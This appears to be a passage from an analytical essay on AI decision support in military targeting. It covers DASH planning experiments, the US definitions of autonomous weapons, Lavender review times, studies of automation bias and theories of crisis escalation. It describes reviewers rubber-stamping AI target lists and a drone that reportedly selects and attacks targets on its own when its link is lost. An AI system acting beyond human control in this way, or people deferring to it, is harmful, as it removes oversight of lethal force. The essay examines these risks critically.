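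DASH 1 had the clearest design. According to the official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), battle managers first worked through a scenario without help, then a similar one with the new tools. Teams produced three times as many valid solutions with the tools as without them. But the unaided run always came first, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Giving half the teams the tools first would have separated the two effects.

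The Air Force gave two different impressions of how well the software performed in its DASH 2 experiment. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software was as accurate as people after two weeks of development. Days later, Major General Robert Claude told reporters that its plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the general's caution with the press release's enthusiasm.

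The general said the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. A tired officer is less likely to notice such errors than absurd ones. Both accounts could be true if the people made about as many mistakes as the AI.

The number of solutions makes them harder to check. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each would need five hours to review the solutions to one problem. At least one tool had a validity rate of 70 per cent, at which 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be invalid. Henley says a single adjustment would have raised the rate above 90 per cent. In practice an officer would look only at the top few solutions, so how the tool ranks them matters as much as its overall error rate.

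The most striking results came from DASH 3, a September 2025 test in which American, British and Canadian staff faced problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting warship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, against 48 per cent of the human plans. The organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, from the AI. The official figures show a large improvement in speed but do not quite agree. They put the AI's planning time at less than one minute, but a plan made "up to 90%" faster than the human time of 19 minutes would take nearly two.

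In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, explained why the comparison favoured the machine. The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems under time pressure. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships and electronic warfare. One participant had only two years' training. Both sides received about 20 pages of background, which people forgot under stress but the software retained. The company with the 97 per cent tool had also cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the text so that its program could use them.

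The headline also compares the best of several tools with people in general. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores, so the typical tool may have done much worse. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best human team, or the average tool with the average team. Even so, if the judging was sound, the result shows that software can beat stressed staff on unfamiliar problems when someone has prepared its data well. Real crises are often stressful and unfamiliar, but the data available in them is seldom so well prepared.

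Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for turning a problem into an executable plan. If software did all 13, and each step was right 97 per cent of the time independently of the others, only 67 per cent of plans would have no errors. People could catch some errors by checking the work between steps, but this would take up some of the time saved. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use.

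A follow-up in May 2026, called MASH, joined three of the steps. In *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, Henley quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could do five or six in that time with the software. Developers sat behind the operators and fixed problems as they arose. That is a good way to improve a tool, but the software may now be well suited only to that scenario.

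In July, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that staff were still analysing the MASH data, but that early trends again showed much faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). Another DASH experiment ended in September. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes measurements of operators' workload but gives no error rates.

### Deception, surprise and the enemy's response

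Henley's accounts of DASH mention no opposing team that tried to fool the software. A real enemy would put out decoys, send false radio signals and perhaps tamper with the data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that AI performs poorly when its incoming data is poisoned or unlike its training data. A program that learned to find tanks in pictures of European winters may fail in a desert. Its confidence score may not reveal the problem, because image classifiers can give wrong answers high scores.

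The tests also covered only some kinds of surprise. DASH 3 was new to the participants, but the briefing papers gave its rules, weapons and probabilities of success. It therefore could not show how a tool would cope with a weapon that wasn't listed, or with an ally suddenly closing its airspace. The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so staff announced closed airfields and delays themselves.

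The published results also don't measure how the enemy would respond. The Air Force scored plans on whether they were viable and tactically valid, and the tools weighed factors such as risk, fuel, timing and routes. NATO's choice of Tomahawks in Bosnia would probably have scored well on all of these, although Serb leaders took it as a major escalation.

An exercise could test whether a plan would alarm the enemy. Officers playing the enemy would see only what enemy sensors would detect, then write down what they thought was happening and what they would do next. The organisers could score each plan on those answers as well as on fuel and timing. They could also compare the software's plans with human ones to find out whether the faster planner was also more likely to alarm the other side.

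## How planning support differs from autonomous targeting

Every planning tool described so far, including Lavender, leaves a person to order the strike, while an autonomous weapon needs no such order once someone has switched it on. Most proposed rules on military AI apply only to autonomous weapons, so it matters where the boundary between the two lies and whether the people using planning tools are really deciding to strike.

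### The American definition

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by its operator. A weapon that would attack without further input still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it, and the directive calls such a weapon operator-supervised.

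A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software can still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones and time the shot. The operator may select a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model, because the weapon would then be selecting which tanks to attack.

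Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case that the Pentagon's definition does not settle. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether the operator selected those targets or the drones did.

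The directive allows autonomous weapons, but most need approval from three senior officials before development and from three before fielding. Some supervised systems that defend bases and ships are exempt. Every weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this does not require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy.

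In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered on 5 June that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a January Pentagon memo on AI apparently dropped the requirement for human judgment. The 2023 directive still contains that requirement, and leaving it out of a memo does not necessarily repeal it.

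### One strike at five levels

Suppose an army fears a rocket attack from a nearby valley. Software could be used in a strike on the launchers at any of five levels.

| Level | What the software does | If nobody responds | Under Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forecasts | Estimates that rockets will probably come from the valley tonight | No strike | Outside its scope |
| 2. Lists targets | Marks six trucks as likely launchers | No strike | Outside its scope |
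| 3. Ranks plans | Recommends sending a drone against the third truck at 21.40 | No strike | Outside its scope |
| 4. Acts unless stopped | Aims at the truck and fires after 30 seconds unless an operator cancels | Strike | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon |
| 5. Selects and attacks alone | Searches the valley and attacks whatever it classifies as a launcher | Strike | Autonomous weapon |

Model 13 works at level 1, Gospel and Lavender at level 2, and Model 32 and Fire Factory at level 3. Maven covers levels 2 and 3. The boundary between planning support and autonomous weapons lies between levels 3 and 4. If an officer does nothing because they are asleep or overwhelmed, a strike goes ahead at level 4 but not at level 3.

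A weapon's level of autonomy depends on both what it can do and how an army uses it. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone that its maker, Anduril, has marketed as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises, which would put it at level 4. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target, so in practice the drone was semi-autonomous.

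The Hornet attack drone can switch from decision support to autonomous targeting in flight. It costs $10,000 to $11,000 and is made by the company of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Ukraine uses it against Russian supply routes. The Insider reports that its software compares the camera image with reference pictures of military equipment. It also looks for details such as tyre tracks, the black number plates of Russian military vehicles and the letters V and Z painted on them. The drone ranks what it finds and offers the operator options, and the operator only has to confirm one. If it loses contact with its base, it selects a target and attacks without the operator.

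The Insider does not give a source for this last claim or say how often it happens. Russian jamming regularly cuts the links to drones, so it may be common. It is also unclear whether the Hornet can attack anything it recognises or only targets within limits the operator set before launch. An American weapon with such a mode would normally need the senior approvals, even if an operator usually controlled it.

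A drone that can hit its target after losing contact with its operator is not necessarily autonomous. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with drones that could do this, but according to Just Security, operators had already picked the final targets on their screens. The Hornet, by contrast, reportedly selects its own targets.

A planning tool behaves differently from an autonomous weapon when its link fails. If Model 32 lost its connection to an artillery unit, the officer would have to plan by hand, and no gun would fire in the meantime. But a planning tool's mistakes can spread further than an autonomous weapon's. If a Hornet misidentifies a truck, it destroys that one truck, whereas an overly broad definition of a militant in Lavender can wrongly mark whole groups of people.

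### What depends on the boundary

In the United States, the distinction between planning support and autonomous targeting determines how much testing the software needs. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. It excludes systems that are not weapons, so a tool that only recommends targets does not have to meet this standard. No opposing team appears in the published accounts of the Air Force's DASH experiments, for instance. Planning tools still fall under the Pentagon's general principles for AI, which call for testing and human responsibility but are much less specific than the directive. The laws of war also apply to any strike the tools help to plan.

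American lawmakers have proposed strengthening the existing rules and extending them to planning tools. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a defence bill would write parts of the directive into law and require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons. The Minab strike would probably not count as such an incident, since officers had approved the coordinates before anyone fired the missile. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a bill from June, would go further and apply requirements for human judgment to any "artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon develops, buys or operates. Another bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would sort weapons and supporting AI by how much human judgment each needs to limit the risk to civilians and American personnel.

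International negotiators have focused on levels 4 and 5. The main talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026 they failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A group of experts will instead draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) attributes the failure to Russia, while JURIST names both Russia and the United States, which wanted voluntary rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

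Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons might not affect strike planning. UN guidance defines these weapons as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. This excludes Maven, Gospel and any other tool whose output a person approves. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have not agreed on a definition, so the experts could choose a wider one. But states that could not agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons are unlikely to accept one that also covers their planning software.

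A second UN process is broad enough to include decision support. Chatham House describes a December 2025 resolution on AI in the military domain that encourages discussion among governments and others, as well as a three-day meeting planned for June 2026. The resolution creates no binding rules, and Chatham House considers a binding framework unlikely in the short term.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was also partly about autonomous weapons. The company's July 2025 contract had terms of service that restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy on 9 January 2026 requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to change its terms. On 27 February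 Hegseth directed that the company be labelled a "supply chain risk", which requires Pentagon suppliers to remove Claude from products they use for Pentagon work. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

The war with Iran began the next day, and press reports soon said that Claude was being used in Maven. This use was compatible with Anthropic's objection, which covered weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement, but not sorting intelligence or ranking targets for an officer. CSIS reports that Anthropic challenged the label in court, with mixed results in the first months, and that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX agreed to supply models for classified networks. The planning work can continue whichever company's model the Pentagon uses.

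Some analysts think it is out of date to draw the boundary around individual weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would bring planning software under the rules. Just Security finds it unclear how current definitions would classify AI agents that propose courses of action and then help carry them out. The Pentagon may be preparing for such agents. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) says a revised American targeting doctrine describes a possible future move from people starting actions to AI starting them under human control. Sputnik is Russian state media and was relaying a Western report on an internal document, so the claim needs to be checked against the doctrine itself.

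### How much time each target gets

American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds. That interval measures only the pace of the attacks, though it is sometimes taken as the time a person had to consider each target. The average review time per target is the number of reviewers multiplied by the hours each one works, divided by the number of targets to review. The result varies widely with the assumptions, all of which are invented here except the 1,000 strikes in 24 hours.

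| Who reviews what | Average time per target |
|---|---|
| One person reviews all 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| 20 people, working 12 hours each, review all 1,000 | 14 minutes |
| The same 20 review only 100 new targets, because staff approved the other 900 before the war | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| The same 20 review 5,000 proposals and approve 1,000 | Just under 3 minutes |

The third case is quite possible, since officials had reportedly been building the Iranian target list for years. But early approval helps only if someone checks the target again before the attack. Staff had years to study the school in Minab, and it was still on the list. According to Chatham House, Admiral Brad Cooper said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. That does not show whether approval was one of those processes.

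The evidence from Gaza is more direct because it comes from people who said they reviewed targets. In Yuval Abraham's investigation of Lavender, one officer said they spent about 20 seconds on each target early in the war and approved dozens a day. The main check was that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in the relevant roles. The officer felt that a human reviewer added only a stamp of approval.

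At 20 seconds per name, one person would need about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days, to check the 37,000 names that Lavender reportedly marked. If about one name in ten was wrong, as the officers said, most of the wrong names probably belonged to men who were not militants, and listening for a male voice would not catch those errors.

In a statement that Chatham House quotes, the Israeli military says its "information systems are merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". This statement, like the military's rule that analysts check each target independently, describes how the work is meant to be done. The officers were describing what they did, so both accounts could be accurate. To refute the officers, the military would have to show how long reviews took and what else analysts looked at.

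### Experiments on automation bias

More time helps only if reviewers are willing to disagree with the software. Michael Horowitz, who had earlier helped revise Directive 3000.09 at the Pentagon, tested that willingness with Lauren Kahn in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether aircraft in briefly shown images were friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

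In Horowitz and Kahn's study, how far people trusted AI depended on how much they knew about it. Those who knew least were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Trust also varied with the difficulty of the task and the description of the aid's competence. The study is partly out of date, because far more people now use AI every day, and it sampled the general public rather than officers.

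Colin Holbrook and colleagues found a much larger effect in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). They simulated drone strikes in two experiments, with 135 and 423 participants. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to classify one of the images without its mark and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing. However, the task was deliberately hard, and participants had only their memory of the images to rely on.

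The effort required to disagree with an AI also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who had to correct errors as well as flag them were less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. People who were sceptical of AI found more of the errors, but paying participants for good performance made no consistent difference. This was ordinary office-style work with no lives at stake, but an officer who can approve a target with one click and must write a justification to reject it faces a similar incentive.

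Professional training does not remove the problem. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI, six written cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. Half received sound advice on every case, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored about 85 per cent and the second about 73 per cent. The second group evidently caught some of the errors but missed enough to do noticeably worse.

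None of these studies observed military staff approving real targets in a setting where they could consult colleagues and lawyers or request another satellite image. They do show that the freedom to refuse does not by itself make a person's approval an independent check. Bad advice made people worse at tasks they could partly do alone. Some of this deference is not specific to machines, since people also follow confident colleagues. The fairest comparison is therefore with how staff review a target list that human analysts drew up.

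### Whether approval is a real check

Defenders of the current arrangements can point out that the final approval is only one part of the review. CSIS describes analysts who check AI-generated image labels before anyone chooses a weapon. Lawyers and commanders may then study a planned target over several days, so a quick final approval can be reasonable. People sometimes catch mistakes, as when an Israeli officer noticed that a program had mistranslated a word for a payment. An officer who is legally accountable for a strike also has a strong reason to review it carefully.

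Critics reply that these safeguards date from a time when staff produced targets slowly. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that Western forces cannot keep their present model of oversight while targeting at machine speed. Summers wants allied governments to redesign oversight and agree now on which judgements must stay with people.

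Summers also points to a second judgement that a rushed review could lose. In British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike may still split a coalition or anger a country whose support a peace settlement needs. No fixed rule settles the policy question, which matters most for escalation. The Tomahawk strikes in Bosnia needed this kind of political review. When time is short, an army may keep the legal check, which it must be able to defend afterwards, and give the political one less attention.

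Both sides may be right about different operations. If the officers' accounts are accurate, approval was largely a formality for many of the people Lavender marked early in the Gaza war. In Iran, approval may have been thorough for targets that staff had studied for years and hurried for those added during the war. The Pentagon has released too little information to show whether this is true.

Investigators could probably use the targeting software's records to largely determine how carefully officers review proposed targets. The software can log when a reviewer opened a file, which images and documents they looked at, and when they approved or rejected the target. Investigators could then compare quiet days with busy ones. If the software's proposals were equally good on both, but officers rejected 20 per cent on quiet days and 2 per cent on busy ones, workload would be the most likely reason.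 Investigators would also need to know when each target was first approved and last checked, to distinguish careful advance work from old records that nobody had looked at again.

A low rejection rate could mean either that officers were careless or that the proposals were good. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting false images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. An army could do the same in exercises by adding schools and clinics, mislabelled as military sites, to reviewers' target lists. Suppose reviewers caught 90 of 100 when they had an hour for each target, but only 30 when they had a minute. Commanders would then know roughly how many targets their staff could review in a day before they missed too many errors.

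## Arguments that AI raises or lowers the risk

Even with better human review, an accurate forecast or a sound plan can be dangerous, because it can change what a leader thinks is at stake. Scholars have described several ways this could push a crisis towards war, and critics have answered most of them. Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that evidence cannot yet settle the debate as it applies to nuclear weapons, because armed forces have barely begun to combine them with modern AI.

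Horowitz, who co-wrote the nine-country study of automation bias, thinks optimists and pessimists may each be right at different times. People tend to overestimate how well a new technology works and stop looking for its errors, but years later they may underestimate it. Erica Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, also expects the effect to vary, because "military AI" covers everything from sorting satellite images to flying drones. The arguments are therefore easier to judge one at a time, by asking what evidence would count against each.

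### Pre-emption

The earlier example of a government deciding whether to strike first has a general form. Let *p* be the chance that the enemy will attack, *A* the loss from being struck first and *B* the loss from striking first, with peace counted as zero. Striking first looks better when *p* × *A* is greater than *B*, or

*p* > *B* / *A*

With the earlier figures, *A* = 100 and *B* = 60, the threshold is 0.60. Suppose the true chance of attack is 0.50. The expected loss from waiting is then 50, less than the 60 from striking, so the government should wait. If its software wrongly estimates the chance at 0.65, the expected loss from waiting appears to be 65, and the government strikes. The error of 15 percentage points has raised the chance of war from 50% to 100%. If *B* were 80, the threshold would be 0.80, and the same error would not change the decision.

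Daniel Ellsberg worked out this threshold at RAND and called it the "critical risk". In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), he warned that when the critical risk is low, a first strike can look rational even on very ambiguous signs of attack. Any warning system occasionally produces such signs.

A government's own planning software can lower this threshold by reducing *B*, as in the earlier example. The enemy's software can also lower it by raising *A*, because a better-planned attack does more damage. If *A* rises from 100 to 150 and *B* stays at 60, the threshold falls from 60 to 40 per cent, even though the government itself has changed nothing. It would then strike on the correct forecast of 0.50.

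Each side's fear of attack can also increase the other's. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational rivals could become trapped because each fears what the other fears. He described a "multiplier" that makes a small initial chance of attack larger. In a simplified example with invented figures, two governments each put the chance of being attacked at 30 per cent and would strike if their estimate reached 60 per cent. A false alarm raises the first government's estimate by 20 points, to 50 per cent, so it puts its missiles on alert. The second government sees the alert and raises its own estimate, which alarms the first again. If each adds half of the other's increase to its own estimate, the first government's estimate levels off at about 57 per cent and it waits. If each adds 70 per cent of the other's increase, the first government's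 estimate rises towards 69 per cent, so it crosses the 60 per cent threshold.

Ellsberg suggested that this interaction matters most when both sides have a low critical risk. Forecasting software could make it stronger or weaker. If each side's model treats the other side's alert as a warning sign, the two models could go through several rounds of warnings in minutes. A model that classified the enemy's alert as a response to its own side's alert would weaken the interaction, but its developers would have to think of that beforehand.

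A good forecast can also prevent a war. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, attacks follow 20 per cent of the time when the forecast chance is 20 per cent. A frightened cabinet that guesses the chance of an attack is 65 per cent might hold back if it trusted a calibrated forecast of 20 per cent. James Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, mostly argues that AI raises the risk, but accepts that it could reduce false alarms. Johnson thinks this would help most in countries without the advanced satellites and radars of the United States and Russia. China, for instance, might become better at telling nuclear from conventional weapons in an incoming attack. Lonergan expects better predictions to help deterrence if the algorithms are reliable and the data are not badly biased.

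Those conditions are hardest to verify for the forecasts that matter most, because surprise attacks are rare and leave few cases to check. Someone must also decide which kind of error to risk. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling pointed out that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. More money and ingenuity can reduce both errors, but at a given level of quality, reducing one generally increases the other. After a failure like 7 October, generals have reason to demand a more sensitive setting.

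Ellsberg proposed changing the payoffs. If American missiles are in submarines, in hardened silos or on the move, they can survive a Soviet attack, so Moscow gains little by striking first. Its *B* approaches its *A*, and waiting becomes the better choice even if an American attack looks nearly certain. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, similarly wanted forces that would not "go off like a match" in a fireworks factory when warning lights flashed. This is the most robust of the proposed safeguards because it works even if the forecast is wrong.

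The pre-emption argument assumes that leaders act on their estimate of *p*. If governments that thought an attack was likely had usually dispersed their forces and waited, forecasts would matter less than the formula implies. The closest historical test is the Soviet RYAN programme, which looked for signs of an American nuclear attack.

### Prediction and judgment

In the formula, *p* is a prediction, while *A* and *B* are judgments. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay define prediction as filling in missing information from data, and judgment as deciding what each outcome is worth. Two ministers could accept the same forecast of 0.50, yet one who puts *B* at 60 would wait and one who puts it at 40 would strike. A more accurate forecast would not resolve their disagreement about *B*.

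Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that AI makes judgment more valuable by making prediction easier. A headquarters that receives 500 forecasts a day instead of five has to decide far more often which ones matter and what to risk on them. Commanders can sometimes make these decisions in advance and have software apply them as rules, but situations in war vary so much that junior staff end up making many of the judgments.

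Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore sort military work by the quality of the data and the difficulty of the judgment. The examples in this table apply their scheme to cases already described.

| Data | Judgment | Likely result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | Settled in advance | Software does well | Assigning refuelling tankers to aircraft |
| Sparse or unreliable | Settled in advance | Software makes dangerous errors | Striking a site listed in an outdated record |
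| Plentiful | Difficult | People do best with software's help | Deciding which cities to defend tonight |
| Sparse or unreliable | Difficult | People do better | Deciding whether a rival is about to start a war |

AI can make human judgment more valuable without increasing the supply of it. In its exercises, the XVIII Airborne Corps did with 20 people what had once taken more than 2,000. The army lost little if the people it no longer needed had only copied data between systems, but it lost some of that judgment if they included people who noticed when a target looked wrong. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, warn that good data and clear judgment may both be missing in war.

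Their argument predates language models that can draft a whole course of action and, if asked, suggest how much each outcome matters. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) agrees that judgment matters more as machine intelligence becomes abundant, but questions whether judgment will remain exclusively human. An officer who accepts Model 32's ranking already relies on judgment built into the software by whoever set its weights.

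Training is the remedy most often proposed. Goldfarb and Lindsay want better-educated, technically skilled staff who can tell when a prediction rests on bad data. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, wants commanders to learn to question the systems' answers, because people tend to overestimate new technology. An exercise could test Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory that armies using AI will need more human judgment, by hiding politically disastrous targets among ordinary ones. If a small team with AI caught as many of the disastrous targets as a large staff without it, armies would need less additional judgment than the theory predicts.

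### Speed

When one side plans strikes faster, its rival has to prepare to respond faster, which leaves both with less time to talk, make an offer or change their minds. Johnson argues that this pressure would speed up cycles of action and reaction and leave fewer ways to calm a crisis. Horowitz describes how the pressure could affect nuclear forces. A government that feared losing a conventional war before it had time to think properly about nuclear weapons might decide to launch them as soon as it detected an attack, or give local commanders advance permission to fire. Haste also makes leaders more likely to rely on snap judgments.

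Many Chinese scholars share this fear. Sam Bresnick (2024), in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict*, reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future war. Most of the scholars worked for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, or for defence industry organisations. The vast majority worried that faster operations and delegating decisions to machines could make a conflict escalate uncontrollably. Most existing Chinese theory, by contrast, holds that Beijing can control a military crisis and benefit from it, and PLA guidance from 2013 even treats measured escalation as useful. Bresnick cautions that the articles are not official guidance and finds no sign that Beijing will soon change its approach. The articles show that the concern is not only American, but they add arguments rather than evidence that AI has this effect.

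Some writers imagine a "flash war" that escalates faster than people can control it. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* compares it with the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices down and most of the way back up in about half an hour. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading after a sharp fall, and the centre proposes something similar for military AI. The comparison suits autonomous weapons better than planning tools, where the danger is that people hurry because they have a plan ready and think the enemy does too.

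Faster staff work could also give leaders more time to decide, as long as rivals don't shorten their deadlines in response. In an invented example, a government has 12 hours to answer an ultimatum and its staff need nine to prepare the options, which leaves the leaders three. If software cuts the staff work to one hour, the leaders have 11. But if the rival knows this and sets a three-hour deadline in the next crisis, the leaders have only two, less than they had without the software.

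Goldfarb and Lindsay doubt that war will speed up as much as others expect. If more people must judge what the predictions mean, more people can object, which may lead to second-guessing and delay. Horowitz adds that leaders dislike anything that limits their choices in a conflict and that armed forces want weapons that work, so they have good reasons not to automate a nuclear response. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) also considers such automation very unlikely. It notes that AI was used widely in the 2026 Iran war and that the feared link to nuclear decisions did not appear. This is weak reassurance, however, because Iran had no nuclear weapons. The same commentary warns that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut the time for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to less than 10, no matter how slowly staff plan.

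Requiring a person to approve each strike may not slow anything down, since hurried approval can become rubber-stamping. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns of such rubber-stamping. A better safeguard would guarantee time for review. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, suggests automated warnings that pause an engagement. For planning tools, a government could require a fixed delay before the first strike on any new kind of target, with an exception for forces under attack.

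Records of how staff and leaders spent their time in a crisis could show whether planning software rushes leaders' decisions. If staff planned faster than in earlier crises, but leaders deliberated for as long and exchanged as many messages with the enemy, the software would have sped up the planning without rushing the decision.

### Misreading

Governments in a limited war also communicate through what they attack and what they spare. A three-day pause may be an offer to talk, and a strike on a new kind of target may be a threat. The enemy has to infer the meaning from the pattern and will usually assume that someone chose it for a reason, which may be wrong if planning software produced the pattern.

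A program might schedule attacks on six air-defence radars for the same night because enough refuelling tankers are free. If the radars happen to lie along the route to a nuclear missile base, what the planners see as an efficient timetable would look to the enemy like an attempt to open a path to its missiles. If the program then leaves a two-day gap because ammunition is short, the enemy might take the gap for an offer of talks and feel deceived when the bombing resumes.

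Johnson treats such misunderstandings as a modern form of the inadvertent escalation that Posen described. Lonergan points to the opacity of AI as a further difficulty. If developers cannot reconstruct why a model recommended a strike, the government that carried it out may struggle to explain it, even when it wants to. Governments also have reasons to keep their software secret, which makes it harder for the enemy to know what the software can do.

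Rivals can also misjudge each other's technology. Johnson notes that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they rely on outdated or inaccurate figures, and compares this to Cold War fears of a "missile gap". A government that overestimates its enemy's software may mistake an accident for a deliberate act.

But people have long misread one another without AI. Human planners chose the Tomahawks in Bosnia, and human commanders crossed the 38th parallel in Korea. Bad weather, shortages and rivalry between services also shape human campaigns, along with policy. Software could reduce the problem, because it can check every plan against a list of sensitive sites, including plans that tired staff finish late at night. Someone would have to write that list and keep it up to date, as the Minab strike showed.

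Governments could also test the software before using it. CSIS's *AI and the Future of Conflict* describes how the research group that Benjamin Jensen directs looks for models that are overconfident, misread an adversary's intentions, recommend force too early or become unstable under time pressure. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) propose telling the model to consider how an adversary might react and reducing the randomness of its answers, a simpler measure that they tested in simulated crises.

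Testing one's own software does not help the enemy understand it, so Horowitz proposes confidence-building measures, such as regular talks and information sharing, to help rivals avoid a war neither wants. Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military AI. Horowitz would add an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. It would give governments a channel to explain how they deploy AI systems. A similar channel could let them tell an enemy that a strike was a mistake, but this would help only if the enemy believed them.

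Binding limits on military AI would be harder to enforce than limits on missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked the same from the outside, only one of which was banned. No comparable measurement can show what an AI program will recommend in a crisis, and its owner can change the program as soon as the inspectors leave.

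Researchers could test whether the aims behind strikes planned by software are harder to interpret. They could show intelligence officers the maps and times of two sets of strikes, one planned by people and one by software, and ask what the attacker wanted. If the officers identified the attacker's aims equally well in both sets, this argument would be much weaker.

### Exposure

A nuclear power can deter an attack if enough of its missiles would survive one. Many states protect their missiles by moving them on trucks or submarines. Horowitz describes how AI could make the trucks and submarines harder to hide. Drones could watch roads for long periods, and software could combine their images with other intelligence to follow mobile launchers almost in real time. Sensors in narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines as they passed.

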